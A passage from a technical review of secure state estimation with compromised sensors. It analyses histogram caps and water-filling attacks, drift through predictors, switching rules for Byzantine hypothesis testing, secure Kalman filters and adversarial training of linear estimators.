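| Cap | 3 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Spare room | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

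The honest residuals average zero, so the estimate equals the prediction, which is correct here. Without caps, an attacker who took over the eight lowest sensors and moved them all to +2 would shift the average by 1.15 metres. With caps, the last bin has room for only two more readings.

### The water-filling attack

Suppose the attacker replaces an honest residual r with a false one b, and the check accepts b. If the estimator averages m accepted readings, the estimate moves by (b − r)/m. For several compromised sensors the total shift is

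(sum of the false residuals − sum of the honest residuals they replace) / m.

To push the estimate upwards, the attacker should make the first sum as large as possible and the second as small as possible. This means filling the spare room in the highest bin with false readings, then the next highest, and so on, and taking over the sensors with the lowest honest readings. Fang and colleagues call this water-filling because the false readings fill the space under the caps as water would, except that they fill the most damaging bins first.

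In the invented example, each additional sensor does less damage than the one before:

| Sensor taken over | Honest residual | False residual | Added shift (metres) | Total shift (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −2 | +2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Second | −1 | +2 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Third | −1 | +1 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Fourth | −1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Fifth | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.50 |

By the fifth compromised sensor, the three highest bins are full. The attacker can then place a false reading no higher than the uncompromised reading it would replace, so the damage levels off at 0.50 metres. Without caps, each additional compromised sensor would increase the shift.

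To carry out this attack, the attacker must know the caps, the current prediction and the honest readings of all the sensors. The attacker may be able to work out the prediction, since Stafström and colleagues cite a proof that an attacker who knows the system's model and can read its sensors can compute the observer's estimate.

### Making the check discard honest evidence

In water-filling, the attacker tries to get every false reading accepted, but having some readings rejected can sometimes do more damage. In the example, an attacker who can compromise eight sensors could choose the eight with the lowest readings, use three of them to fill the two highest bins, and have the other five report absurd values. The check would discard those five, leaving 15 readings that average 0.80 metres, compared with 0.50 for water-filling. The average is higher because the low honest readings that would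 have reduced it are no longer included.

With this option the damage doesn't level off. An attacker who held 14 of the 20 sensors could leave only readings from the two highest bins, which average 1.33 metres, because the caps limit how many readings may agree but don't require any readings in the other bins. A designer could raise an alarm, or rely on the prediction for a while, whenever the check discards many more readings than usual, but that would add another threshold with its own false alarms.

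### Results against the edge attack

Fang and colleagues first tested the caps against the edge attack, using 50 sensors, Gaussian noise with a variance of 10⁻⁴, α = 90% and β = 99.9%. When the attacker picked 40 sensors at random, the error (NRMSE) fell from 5.69 × 10⁻⁴ with the prediction check alone to 5.03 × 10⁻⁵ with the caps. When the attacker chose the most damaging 40 sensors, it fell from 8.34 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.21 × 10⁻⁴. Both errors with the caps match those of the benchmark estimator, which is given the list of uncompromised sensors.

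Without an attack, the protection raised the error here by only about 1%, from 2.25 × 10⁻⁵ for the plain average to 2.28 × 10⁻⁵. But the edge attack is the worst attack on the first stage, not on the second. It relies on putting 40 readings in one bin, which the caps prevent, so an attacker who knew about the caps would spread the false readings out.

### Results against water-filling

For the water-filling tests, Fang and colleagues narrowed the interval to β = 80% and tried five values of α. The attacker chose the most damaging sensors each time. The table gives the NRMSE in units of 10⁻⁵, again for a noise variance of 10⁻⁴. The first row shows the prediction check alone, with β = 99.9%, under the edge attack, which is the worst case for that check.

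| Protection | No attack | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 30 | k = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction check alone | 2.25 | 21.0 | 40.9 | 61.2 | 83.4 |
| Caps, α = 80% | 4.15 | 12.9 | 25.6 | 40.3 | 44.7 |
| Caps, α = 70% | 4.94 | 12.9 | 21.9 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| Caps, α = 60% | 5.24 | 12.9 | 18.6 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| Caps, α = 50% | 6.06 | 12.2 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Caps, α = 40% | 7.14 | 9.31 | 9.33 | 9.33 | 9.33 |
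| Benchmark (knows the honest sensors) | 2.25 | 5.93 | 10.4 | 15.4 | 22.1 |

The damage levels off as in the invented example, and earlier when the caps are lower. With α = 40% it barely grows after k = 10, and with α = 70% it stops growing by k = 30. With α = 80% the caps are high enough that the damage keeps rising up to k = 40.

These flat rows may understate the true worst case, because an attacker could also get readings rejected. Suppose the prediction is correct and the attacker gets the 40 lowest readings rejected. The remaining ten are all more than about 0.84σ above the truth. An interval that contains 80% of honest residuals ends at about 1.28σ, so roughly five of the ten pass the first stage, and they average 1.05σ. The resulting NRMSE is about 17 × 10⁻⁵, which is higher than the worst cases in the table for α = 50% and α = 40%. This calculation could be wrong if the caps near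 the ends of the interval are so low that the check discards those five readings too. Otherwise, the figures for the strictest settings are only lower bounds on the worst-case error.

### What the caps cost when nobody attacks

Fang and colleagues write that the second stage causes "just a slight degradation under no attacks". That is accurate for the edge-attack settings, but with the settings that limit water-filling, the error without an attack at this noise level is between 1.8 and 3.2 times that of the plain average. The 50 sensors are then about as accurate as a plain average of 15 sensors when α = 80%, and of five when α = 40%.

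The absolute error is still small. If the simulation's units are metres, the error with α = 40% is about 4.5 millimetres, which no driver would notice. The increase in error would matter more in a system that needs all 50 sensors to reach the required accuracy.

Low caps raise the nominal error because they make the estimate follow the prediction. In the extreme case, honest readings would fill every bin to its cap, so the accepted residuals would form the same pattern at every step, whatever the sensors reported. If that pattern were symmetric, the estimate would equal the prediction, and its nominal error would be the prediction's error. An attacker with a few sensors could do little against such an estimator, but the estimator would also be using almost nothing from the sensors.

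Protection raised the nominal error by a much smaller factor when the noise was ten times larger (σ = 0.1). The next table shows the trade-off at both noise levels, with the nominal error as a multiple of the plain average's and the worst reported error for k = 40 as a multiple of σ.

| α | Nominal error, σ = 0.01 | Nominal error, σ = 0.1 | Error at k = 40, σ = 0.01 | Error at k = 40, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
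| 80% | 1.84 times | 1.09 times | 2.81σ | 3.48σ |
| 70% | 2.20 times | 1.20 times | 1.63σ | 1.96σ |
| 60% | 2.33 times | 1.29 times | 1.17σ | 1.14σ |
| 50% | 2.69 times | 1.48 times | 0.88σ | 0.60σ |
| 40% | 3.17 times | 1.74 times | 0.59σ | 0.35σ |

An increase of 9% could fairly be called slight, but one of 74% could not.

If every error grew in proportion to the noise, the two columns for nominal error would be identical. They may differ because part of the prediction error comes from the car's movement and does not depend on the noise. At 50 km/h, a car moves about 1.4 centimetres between readings, which is more than one standard deviation of the noise in the first case but only about a seventh of one in the second. A mistake of a few millimetres in predicting that movement would therefore matter much more at the lower noise level.

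The earlier edge-attack results don't fit this explanation well. They imply an interval extending about 4.5σ to each side at both noise levels, but a fixed prediction error should have made the interval wider relative to σ when the noise was low. The difference between the two noise levels is therefore still partly unexplained, and a designer shouldn't assume that either set of figures will apply to another system.

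For Laplacian noise, where the estimator is in effect a median, the caps reduce the error under attack by a larger factor but also raise the nominal (no-attack) error more. With a variance of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and β = 60%, setting α = 40% reduced the worst reported error at k = 40 from 1.66 × 10⁻³ to 1.18 × 10⁻⁴, a factor of 14. The nominal error rose from 2.48 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.99 × 10⁻⁵, a factor of 3.6. The caps help a median so much because, without them, an attacker who controls most of the sensors can move the median to the end of the interval.

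### Choosing α

Whether this protection is worth the error it adds when there is no attack depends on how often attacks happen and how many sensors they reach. Suppose a designer wants the lowest average squared error over time, and the only possible attack is the worst one reported for k = 40. At the lower noise level, caps with α = 40% are better than the prediction check alone if the system is under attack more than about 0.7% of the time. If the attacker can reach only ten sensors, this threshold rises to about 11%. A designer who mainly wants to avoid a large error would use the caps even if attacks were much rarer.

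No single α is best at this noise level. Lowering α from 80% to 60% raises the nominal error by 26% and cuts the worst reported error at k = 40 by 58%. Lowering it from 60% to 40% raises the nominal error by another 36% and halves the worst reported error. Fang and colleagues varied α with β fixed in these tests, so we can't tell how much of the error that the protection adds without an attack comes from the caps and how much from narrowing the interval to 80%. A row with β = 80% and no caps would have separated the two effects.

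### Why the caps can beat an estimator that knows the honest sensors

With 40 sensors compromised and α at 60% or lower, the estimator's reported error is below the benchmark's, even though the estimator has to guess which sensors are false. This can happen because the attacker chooses which sensors to compromise and leaves the benchmark with only the ten highest readings. For Gaussian noise, the highest fifth of the readings averages 1.40σ above the truth, close to the benchmark's reported error of 1.39σ.

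The benchmark only averages those ten readings. The protected estimator also uses the prediction, and its first stage discards honest readings that are unusually far from it, which limits the harm from a biased set of honest sensors. A benchmark that also used the prediction would be a fairer comparison and would presumably do better.

The advantage disappears when fewer sensors are compromised. With k = 10, the benchmark's error is 5.93 × 10⁻⁵, and the protected estimator's is between 1.6 and 2.2 times as large. The advantage would also disappear if many sensors were picked at random, because the benchmark's error for 40 random sensors is 5.03 × 10⁻⁵, below the nominal error for the three lowest settings of α.

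### Drift through the predictor

With α = 80% and k = 40, the error at the lower noise level is 2.81σ, which is too large to come from a single step. An attack can move the average away from the prediction by at most half the interval's width in one step. This is about 1.3σ for β = 80%, or 1.7σ if the interval also allows for the prediction error that the edge-attack results suggested. The rest of the error must come from the prediction itself. The false readings that the check accepts become inputs to later predictions, and if they all push in the same direction, the interval moves that way too.

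Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how fast such an attack can progress in a simpler case. They studied a network traffic detector that stores the average of past data, accepts a new point if it lies within distance r of that average, and updates the average with each accepted point. The attacker's best strategy is to submit points exactly at distance r, always in the same direction.

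The progress of the attack depends on the detector's memory. If the detector starts with n points and keeps every point it accepts, i false points can move the average by at most

r · ln(1 + i/n).

Each new point affects the average less as the detector stores more points, so moving the average by 3r takes at least about 19n false points. If the detector instead keeps only a fixed number of points, n, then i false points move the average by r · i/n, and 3n are enough to move it by 3r. Kloft and Laskov also tried changing which old point the detector discards. Discarding the one most similar to the new point didn't stop the attack from progressing steadily in their simulations, and with high-dimensional data it made the attack faster.

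A predictor for a moving vehicle can't use the slower, logarithmic case, because it has to forget old positions to keep up with the vehicle. But an attacker who controls only some of the data faces another limit. Let ν be the share of new points that are false, and suppose that honest points average zero and that the detector always accepts them. When the average has moved by D, the false points are at D + r. The average stops moving when

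ν(D + r) + (1 − ν) · 0 = D, which gives D = r · ν/(1 − ν).

With a fifth of the data false, the drift stops at 0.25r, and with four fifths false it stops at 4r. This limit holds only if the detector keeps accepting the honest points. Once the interval has moved far enough to exclude them, they no longer pull it back. Later in their analysis, Kloft and Laskov drop the assumption that honest points are accepted, and consider a detector that stops learning when it rejects too much honest data.

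If the attacker controls every sensor, no uncompromised readings remain to correct the prediction, and an error in position does not die away on its own. For such systems, Stafström and colleagues propose a stabilising local controller. This seems better suited to a plant that operates near a set point than to a car that can go anywhere.

Fang and colleagues tested for drift with 40 of 50 sensors compromised, α = 60%, β = 80% and a water-filling attack that always pushed in the same direction. The NRMSE was 1.86 × 10⁻⁴ over 150 steps and 2.80 × 10⁻⁴ over 70,000, about 1.5 times as large, which they regard as a small increase. However, at one reading per millisecond, 70,000 steps last only 70 seconds.

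Two run lengths can't show whether the error had levelled off or was still growing. Kloft and Laskov's analysis doesn't settle this either, because their detector keeps updating a simple average, while the predictor's rule stays fixed after training and only its inputs change. A vehicle that drives for hours would need much longer tests. An occasional position fix from a source the attacker can't reach would also limit the drift.

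### How far the results carry over

All of these results come from simulated journeys in which the estimator tracks one coordinate of a vehicle's position. Fang and colleagues say some tests with more dimensions gave similar results, but they don't report the figures.

The caps rely more heavily than the prediction check on the simulation's assumption that sensors are identical and have independent noise. The caps reflect how widely honest residuals normally spread, so honest readings that agree unusually well look like an attack. This could happen with satellite receivers on the same vehicle, since atmospheric delays affect them all in the same way. It could also happen if the noise became smaller than it was in the training data. More residuals would then fall into the central bins, and the caps would discard some of them even though the sensors had become more accurate.

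A group also needs many sensors before its histogram is informative. With 50 sensors and 25 bins, each bin holds two readings on average. A vehicle with three position sensors could use the prediction check, but the designer would learn very little from caps on its bins.

The training data must also be free of attacks. The predictor, the interval and the caps all come from the same recordings, so an attacker who could add false readings to those recordings might raise the caps in the bins that a later attack would use. Fang and colleagues leave attacks on the training data to future work.

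The fusion step uses maximum likelihood with a known noise distribution, so the predictor is the only learned part of the tested system. Fang and colleagues found that highly optimised learned fusion came close to these results and that less optimised versions added some error, but they give no figures for either. For an estimator that compares sensors with one another or gives them very different weights, the most damaging bins may not be at the end of the interval. In that case, an attacker would have to search for them, and the worst-case figures for averages and medians would no longer apply.

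## Rules that use every sensor unless an attack is suspected

Fang and colleagues' caps reduce the damage from an attack but make the estimate less accurate when there is no attack. Ren, Yan and Mo (2017), in *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Byzantine Sensors*, ask whether this kind of loss is avoidable. Instead of estimating a position, they study the simpler task of deciding between two hypotheses, with each new round of sensor readings adding evidence. They work out exactly how much attack-free performance a designer must give up for protection in this task, and show that some kinds of noise require no loss at all.

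Suppose nine position sensors watch a parked vehicle that is at either 0 or 1 metre. Each sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 1 metre. An attacker controls two of the sensors throughout, knows the true position and the decision rule, and can make those two sensors report anything.

### Efficiency and security

The probability of a wrong decision usually shrinks exponentially as readings accumulate, roughly as e^(−ρT) after T rounds, where ρ is the rate. Ren and colleagues call a rule's rate without an attack its efficiency, and its rate under the worst attack on k sensors its security. Both rates are measured under whichever hypothesis has the higher error.

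Let C be the best rate that a single honest sensor can achieve. This quantity, the Chernoff information, measures how easily the readings reveal which hypothesis is true. For Gaussian noise and two positions a distance D apart, C = D²/(8σ²), which is 1/8 for the parked vehicle. No rule can exceed these limits:

efficiency ≤ N·C,

security ≤ (N − 2k)·C, or zero if k is at least N/2.

The first limit depends on the number of sensors because their noises are independent. The probability that all of them give misleading readings at once is the product of their individual probabilities, so the combined rate is the sum of their individual rates.

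The second limit comes from the same kind of imitation attack as the half limit. If the vehicle is at 0, the attacker makes the first k sensors report as if the vehicle were at 1 metre. If it is at 1 metre, the attacker makes the last k sensors report as if it were at 0. Only the N − 2k sensors in the middle then carry any information.

A further limit links the two rates. Compare these situations:

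- The vehicle is at 0 and nobody attacks.
- The vehicle is at 1 metre and the attacker makes k sensors report as if it were at 0.

Only the other N − k sensors can tell the situations apart. A mistake when nobody attacks counts against efficiency, and a mistake under attack counts against security. A rule can move the dividing line between its two answers, but this makes one mistake rarer and the other more common. For Gaussian noise the resulting curve has a simple form:

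√efficiency + √security ≤ 2√((N − k)·C).

For other distributions, the curve depends on how well a sensor's history fits each hypothesis. The log-likelihood ratio of a reading is the logarithm of how many times more probable the reading is under hypothesis 1 than under hypothesis 0. Let x be one sensor's average log-likelihood ratio over time. The misfit I₀(x) is the rate at which an average as unusual as x becomes less probable over time if hypothesis 0 is true, and I₁(x) is the same for hypothesis 1. For the parked vehicle, a sensor's misfit with a position is the squared distance between that position and the sensor's average reading, divided by 2σ². With the dividing line between the hypotheses at x, the best possible efficiency is (N − k)·I₀(x) and the best possible security is (N − k)·I₁(x). Moving x traces the curve. Swapping the hypotheses gives a second curve, and a rule has to stay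 within both.

### The switching rule

Ren and colleagues give a rule that reaches these limits. The designer first chooses the desired security z, which can be at most (N − 2k)·C. After each round, the rule works as follows:

1. Compute every sensor's misfit with each hypothesis.
2. Add up the N − k smallest misfits with hypothesis 0. If the total is below z, choose hypothesis 0.
3. Otherwise, do the same for hypothesis 1.
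4. If neither hypothesis fits closely enough, add up the log-likelihood ratios of all N sensors and choose the hypothesis that the total favours. This is the ordinary rule, which is the best one when there is no attack.

The rule doesn't have to search over subsets, because sorting the misfits is enough to find the N − k best sensors.

For the parked vehicle, the highest possible z is 5/8 (0.625). Suppose the seven honest sensors each average very close to 0 and the two compromised ones report 10 metres. The average of all nine is 2.2 metres, so the ordinary rule would choose 1 metre. The switching rule chooses 0 because the seven smallest misfits for position 0 total almost zero. Now suppose there is no attack and each of the nine sensors averages 0.45 metres. The seven smallest misfits total 0.71 for position 0 and 1.06 for position 1. Neither total is below 0.625, so the switching rule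 uses all nine sensors and chooses 0, since 0.45 is below the midpoint between the two positions.

The rule is secure because the readings of the N − k honest sensors fit the true hypothesis closely unless their noise is very unusual, and the probability of such noise falls at rate z. The false hypothesis cannot pass the same test at the same time, because any two groups of N − k sensors share at least N − 2k members, whose readings cannot fit both hypotheses that closely.

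If neither hypothesis passes, the honest sensors must have had very unusual noise. The security target already allows for a mistake in these cases, so the rule can handle them in whatever way works best when there is no attack. Without an attack, an error therefore occurs only if the ordinary rule is wrong, which becomes rarer at rate N·C, or if N − k honest sensors closely fit the false hypothesis. The curve gives the rate for the second event, and protection reduces efficiency only if that rate is below N·C.

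### Nine yes-or-no sensors

Ren and colleagues' main example has nine sensors that report only 0 or 1, and two of them are compromised. An honest sensor reports 1 with probability 0.02 under hypothesis 0 and 0.6 under hypothesis 1. C is about 0.32, so efficiency can be at most 2.88 and security at most 1.60.

The ordinary rule has no security here. A reading of 1 is 30 times as probable under hypothesis 1 as under hypothesis 0, while a reading of 0 is only about 2.5 times as probable under hypothesis 0 as under hypothesis 1. Two compromised sensors that always report 1 therefore outweigh seven honest sensors that nearly always report 0.

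The table compares the ordinary rule with several protected ones. The trimmed rule discards the two highest and two lowest average log-likelihood ratios and adds up the rest. The counting rule compares the total number of 1s with a threshold tuned for the worst attack.

| Rule | Efficiency | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | 2.88 | 0 |
| Switching rule, z = 1.43 | 2.88 | 1.43 |
| Switching rule, z = 1.60 | 2.73 | 1.60 |
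| Trimmed rule | 2.24 | 1.60 |
| Counting rule | 1.68 | 0.69 |

(For the trimmed rule, Ren and colleagues' own table lists an efficiency of 2.00 and a security of 1.43, but their formulas give the values above.)

The switching rule provides 89% of the maximum security without losing any efficiency. Reaching the maximum lowers its efficiency by about 5%. The trimmed rule loses 22% of the efficiency for the same security, because its rate without an attack is only (N − k)·C. After enough rounds, each additional round divides the probability of a mistake by about 18 under the ordinary rule and by about 9 under the trimmed rule.

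### Why symmetric noise removes the trade-off

For the parked vehicle, a designer can have maximum efficiency and maximum security together. This is possible with the Gaussian curve because √9 + √5, which is about 5.24, is less than 2√7, which is about 5.29. The same is true for any N and k with k below N/2, since √N + √(N − 2k) is never more than 2√(N − k).

Ren and colleagues prove a more general version. Both curves pass through the point where efficiency and security each equal (N − k)·C. The maximum security is k·C below this value, and the maximum efficiency is k·C above it. To reach both, a designer must gain at least one unit of efficiency for each unit of security given up. If the readings under one hypothesis are a mirror image of those under the other, swapping the hypotheses changes nothing, so the exchange rate at that point is exactly one for one. The rate improves further along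 the curve, so the designer gains a little more efficiency than required.

Gaussian readings with different means and the same variance are symmetric in this sense, as are yes-or-no sensors that are wrong equally often under both hypotheses. The sensors in the table are not symmetric, because they miss 40% of the time but raise false alarms only 2% of the time. Starting from the common point at 2.24, lowering security by 0.64 to its maximum of 1.60 lets efficiency rise by only 0.49, when it would need to rise by the same amount. A smaller asymmetry might cause no loss, because of the slack.

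### Trusted sensors and an unknown number of attackers

Suppose N_s of the sensors are protected so that an attacker cannot compromise them. The limit on security is then the larger of (N − 2k)·C and N_s·C. Protection therefore doesn't raise the limit if at least 2k sensors remain unprotected, because the sensors that the imitation attack leaves alone already provide as much information. With nine sensors and k = 2, protecting up to five would not raise the limit. With k = 4, protecting three would raise it from C to 3C.

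Trusted sensors also make some security possible when the attacker can control more than half of the sensors, but more security then means less efficiency. If three of nine Gaussian sensors are trusted and the attacker can take over the other six, security can reach 3C, but efficiency is then at most 3C too, which a rule could achieve by ignoring the six untrusted sensors. A rule that kept the full efficiency of 9C could have a security of at most about 0.2C.

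Designers rarely know how many sensors an attacker will control, so Ren and colleagues extend the rule to cover every number j of compromised sensors from zero up to a chosen maximum k. The extended rule first tests whether the best N − k sensors fit one of the hypotheses, then the best N − k + 1, and so on, with a separate threshold each time. If none of these tests succeeds, it uses the ordinary rule. For Gaussian noise, by the same square-root inequality, one rule can reach the best possible rate, (N − 2j)·C, for every j at once. With nine sensors, a designer could plan for four compromised sensors and lose no efficiency if only two or none were compromised.

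This advantage doesn't extend to every kind of test. Li, Mo and Hao (2019), in *Game Theoretical Approach to Sequential Hypothesis Test with Byzantine Sensors*, study a test that stops once it has enough evidence, and measure its performance by how quickly the logarithm of the error falls with the average number of rounds. Each additional compromised sensor again lowers the best guaranteed performance by two sensors' worth. In their rule, each sensor votes for a hypothesis once its own evidence crosses a threshold, and the first hypothesis to receive N − k votes wins. This is the best possible rule against the worst attack, but without an attack their analysis guarantees only N − k sensors' worth of performance, compared with N for the best unprotected test. Setting k too high as a precaution makes the test take longer.

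### From decisions to estimates

In *Secure State Estimation with Byzantine Sensors*, Ren, Mo and two colleagues apply the same approach to an unknown constant. They choose an acceptable error δ and measure how fast the probability of a larger error falls under the worst attack.

An estimator provably needs only the average of each sensor's readings over time. The full history doesn't help expose false readings, because the attacker can choose any false average and then generate individual readings around it with the same scatter as genuine ones.

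For identical Gaussian sensors, the trimmed average of these long-run averages has the highest possible rate under attack for every δ, (N − 2k)·δ²/(2σ²). Without an attack, a plain average of all the sensors has a rate of N·δ²/(2σ²), while the trimmed average has a rate of (N − k)·δ²/(2σ²), because it discards k of the sensors that could have pulled the estimate back toward the true value. With N = 50 and k = 10, this is a fifth lower. The loss looks smaller when measured by standard error, because the rate describes rare large errors rather than typical ones. The paper gives no estimator that avoids this loss. If the attacker controls more than k sensors, the guaranteed rate falls to zero.

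When the sensors measure different things, the best estimator finds all the states that fit at least N − k sensors to within some tolerance. It widens the tolerance until the smallest ball around those states has radius δ, then reports the centre of the ball. In an example with a two-dimensional state and four sensors, one of them compromised, the error was zero whenever the false change to the reading was at least 3 (with δ = 1) or at least 8 (with δ = 3). Smaller changes did more harm because the false reading still fitted well enough to influence the result.

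### Filters that reproduce the Kalman filter

For a state that changes over time, the natural standard is the Kalman filter, which is optimal for a known linear system with Gaussian noise and no attack. Several related papers build a secure filter that gives the same estimate as the Kalman filter most of the time. Xu, Liu and Mo, in *Secure Estimation for Linear Time-varying Process via Local Estimators*, set out the method in three steps:

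1. Split the Kalman filter into N local estimators, each of which uses only one sensor. A weighted sum of their outputs is exactly the Kalman estimate, and a false reading affects only its own local estimator.
2. Write each local estimate as the true state plus an ordinary error μ and a possible attack ν.
3. Choose the state, μ and ν that minimise ½·μᵀW⁻¹μ + γ·Σ|ν_i|, where W describes the usual spread of the local errors and γ is a setting.

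If the filter sets ν to zero, the third step is ordinary least squares and gives the Kalman estimate. The penalty γ keeps ν at zero unless some local estimate deviates too much. The two filters agree whenever every entry of W⁻¹μ in the ordinary least-squares solution is smaller than γ. A larger γ makes agreement more likely but also raises the upper bound on the damage from an attack.

For identical position sensors at a single moment, this is the same as Han and colleagues' compromise between the average and the median, with a cutoff of γσ². That makes it possible to work out the trade-off for the 50 position sensors:

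| Cutoff | Chance of matching the plain average exactly, no attack | Increase in standard error, no attack | Shift with 10 sensors compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.345σ | under 0.01% | 3% | 0.42σ |
| 2σ | 11% | 0.5% | 0.53σ |
| 3σ | 88% | under 0.1% | 0.75σ |
| 4σ | 99.7% | under 0.1% | 1.00σ |

A designer doesn't need the estimate to match the plain average exactly. With a cutoff of 2σ, the two differ almost nine times out of ten, yet the estimate's standard error is only 0.5% higher. Raising the cutoff to 4σ would make an exact match nearly certain, but it would almost double the damage from an attack and barely reduce the error in normal operation.

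Xu and colleagues tested the filter with three sensors, one of which had 10 added to every reading. With γ = 0.8, the total squared error was 17.7, compared with 42.1 for the Kalman filter. Without an attack, the error fell as γ rose. Under attack, the error was lowest at about γ = 0.6 and rose when the filter was stricter than that.

Later papers have proved security under weaker conditions. Liu, Mo and Garone, in *Local Decompostion of Kalman Filters and Its Application for Secure State Estimation*, proved that the secure filter matches the Kalman filter with a certain probability. They also gave a sufficient condition for it to withstand an attack, but that condition is hard to check and stricter than necessary. Li and Mo, in *Low Complexity Secure State Estimation Design for Linear System with Non-derogatory Dynamics*, require only 2k-sparse observability, provided that each eigenvalue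 of the system has a single eigenvector. They also note that the designer can calculate the probability of a match from the system's equations and noise levels. A later version, Li and Mo's *Efficient secure state estimation against sparse integrity attack for regular linear system*, weakens the observability requirement to detectability.

*Secure Filtering against Spatio-Temporal False Data Attacks under Asynchronous Sampling* (Li, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to sensors that report at irregular times. The attacker can also change a reading's time stamp, delete readings or insert new ones. These changes affect that sensor's local estimator in the same way as a false value, so the same penalty deals with them. The paper proves a bound on the gap between the secure estimate and the one a Kalman filter would give without an attack, and the bound does not depend on what the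 attacker does.

The paper states that, without an attack, the filter recovers the Kalman estimate exactly, but this again requires γ to exceed a quantity that depends on the current noise. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so no fixed γ can guarantee a match at every step. In a simulated power grid with 42 sensors, the secure filter matched the Kalman filter with γ = 400 and visibly differed from it with γ = 2. The test under attack used γ = 2, so the simulations don't show a single setting that both matches the Kalman filter and resists an attack. The false values in that test were random, so it gives little evidence of how close a deliberate attacker could get to the bound.

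*Observability Decomposition-Based Decentralized Kalman Filter and Its Application to Resilient State Estimation* (Lee, 2022) splits the filter according to what each sensor can observe. This version is also optimal when there is no attack.

### What does not carry over to learned estimators

All these results assume known distributions. The switching rule needs the probability of each reading under both hypotheses, and the secure filters need the system's equations and noise levels. A designer could estimate these from attack-free data, but the rates depend on rare events, for which there is little data.

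The proofs also assume independent noise, and Ren and colleagues leave other cases to future work. An error that all the sensors share could make the rule fail. Suppose the parked vehicle is at 0, but atmospheric delay makes every honest sensor read 45 centimetres too high. With z = 0.625, the total misfit of the seven honest sensors settles at about 0.71, so position 0 never passes the test. The rule then relies on all nine sensors, and the two false readings decide the result however long the rule runs.

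The set of compromised sensors must also stay fixed. An attacker who could switch to a different pair each round would corrupt all nine long-run averages within five rounds. Fang and colleagues' check does not have this weakness because it tests each reading separately.

The guarantees apply only after many rounds of readings, and there may not be time for that many when a vehicle is moving. Ren and colleagues compare the rules over short periods, but only without an attack. For the parked vehicle with z = 0.625, the chance that the seven honest sensors fail to fit the true position closely enough is about 99% after one round, 9% after ten and under 0.1% after 20. Whenever this happens, two sufficiently large false readings can force the wrong answer. After a single round, the trimmed rule would be wrong only about 40% of the time against the same attack, although it is less efficient.

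A designer could still copy the structure of the switching rule by using a learned estimator on all the sensors and switching to a more cautious one when the readings look inconsistent. But the proofs would not cover that system, so the designer would have to measure its nominal and worst-case errors.

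## Training an estimator on attacked data

The switching rule and the secure filters need known probabilities or equations. A designer who has only recorded data can instead use adversarial training, which attacks the estimator during training so that it learns to resist. This method discards no readings and sets no thresholds, so both the protection and the accuracy lost when there is no attack come from the fitted parameters.

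Ordinary training chooses the parameters θ of an estimator f to minimise its average error on recorded readings x with true values y. Adversarial training solves

min over θ of E[ max over allowed a of ℓ(f_θ(x + a), y) ].

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimisation is the designer's. Training alternates between them:

1. Take a batch of attack-free readings and their true values.
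2. Search for the changes a, within the attack budget, that most increase the current estimator's error.
3. Adjust θ to reduce the error on x + a, keeping y as the target.
4. Repeat with a new attack, because the old one no longer suits the adjusted estimator.

If the search in step 2 misses the worst attack, the estimator learns to resist only the attacks that the search finds.

A designer who also cares about accuracy without an attack can minimise the nominal error plus λ times the attacked error. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training, and a very large λ gives the nominal error almost no weight. Each λ produces one pair of errors, and these pairs lie on the true trade-off curve only if the designer solves both problems exactly, which is possible for linear estimators but not for most neural networks.

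### An exact solution for linear estimators

Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation*, studied a state z that follows known linear equations with Gaussian noise. Put all the readings from all time steps into one list x. A linear estimator multiplies this list by a fixed matrix L, so the estimate is Lx. The Kalman filter has this form, and its L gives the smallest nominal error. They define

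standard risk: SR(L) = E‖z − Lx‖²,

adversarial risk: AR(L) = E[ max over ‖a‖ ≤ ε of ‖z − L(x + a)‖² ],

where ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. SR is the nominal mean squared error and AR is the worst-case one. Because the maximum is inside the average, the attacker sees the true state and all the noise before choosing a.

Let e = z − Lx be the error before the attack. The attacker wants to maximise ‖e − La‖². This problem isn't convex, but apart from a special case that Zhang and colleagues treat separately, the solution satisfies

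(cI − LᵀL)a = −Lᵀe

for a single number c. The attacker only has to adjust c until the size of a equals ε. The designer's problem is convex in L, so gradient descent on simulated journeys, with suitably shrinking steps, converges to the best L. The result is an adversarially robust Kalman filter.

For any L, the gap between the two risks satisfies

2ε·E‖Lᵀe‖ + ε²·μ_min ≤ AR(L) − SR(L) ≤ 2ε·E‖Lᵀe‖ + ε²·μ_max,

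where μ_min and μ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of LᵀL. Expanding the square shows where the terms come from:

‖e − La‖² = ‖e‖² − 2eᵀLa + ‖La‖².

The middle term is the damage from pushing the estimate further in the direction it already errs, and is at most 2ε‖Lᵀe‖. The last term is the damage the attack would do to a perfect estimate, and is at most ε²μ_max. When the budget ε is small, the middle term dominates, so the attacker does most harm by enlarging existing errors.

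### A one-dimensional example

Suppose a vehicle is near a known marker, and its distance from the marker, y, has a standard deviation of one metre. One sensor reports x = y + n, where the noise n has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The estimate of y is Lx, where L is now a single number, the gain. The estimate equals the reading when the gain is 1, and is zero whatever the reading when the gain is 0.

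The error before the attack is e = (1 − L)y − Ln, so SR = (1 − L)² + 0.25L². The attacker can shift the estimate by εL in whichever direction increases the error. The squared error becomes (|e| + εL)², and its average is

AR = SR + 2εL·E|e| + ε²L².

This equals the upper bound, as it always does when the unknown is a single number. For Gaussian noise, E|e| is about 0.80√SR. With ε = 0.5 metres, the risks in square metres are:

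| Gain, L | Nominal error, SR | Worst-case error, AR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (Kalman filter) | 0.200 | 0.645 |
| 0.75 | 0.203 | 0.613 |
| 0.70 | 0.213 | 0.592 |
| 0.61 (lowest worst case) | 0.245 | 0.579 |
| 0.50 | 0.313 | 0.598 |

Gains from 0.80 down to 0.61 form the trade-off curve. A gain of 0.50 is not on the curve because a gain of 0.61 performs better both with and without an attack.

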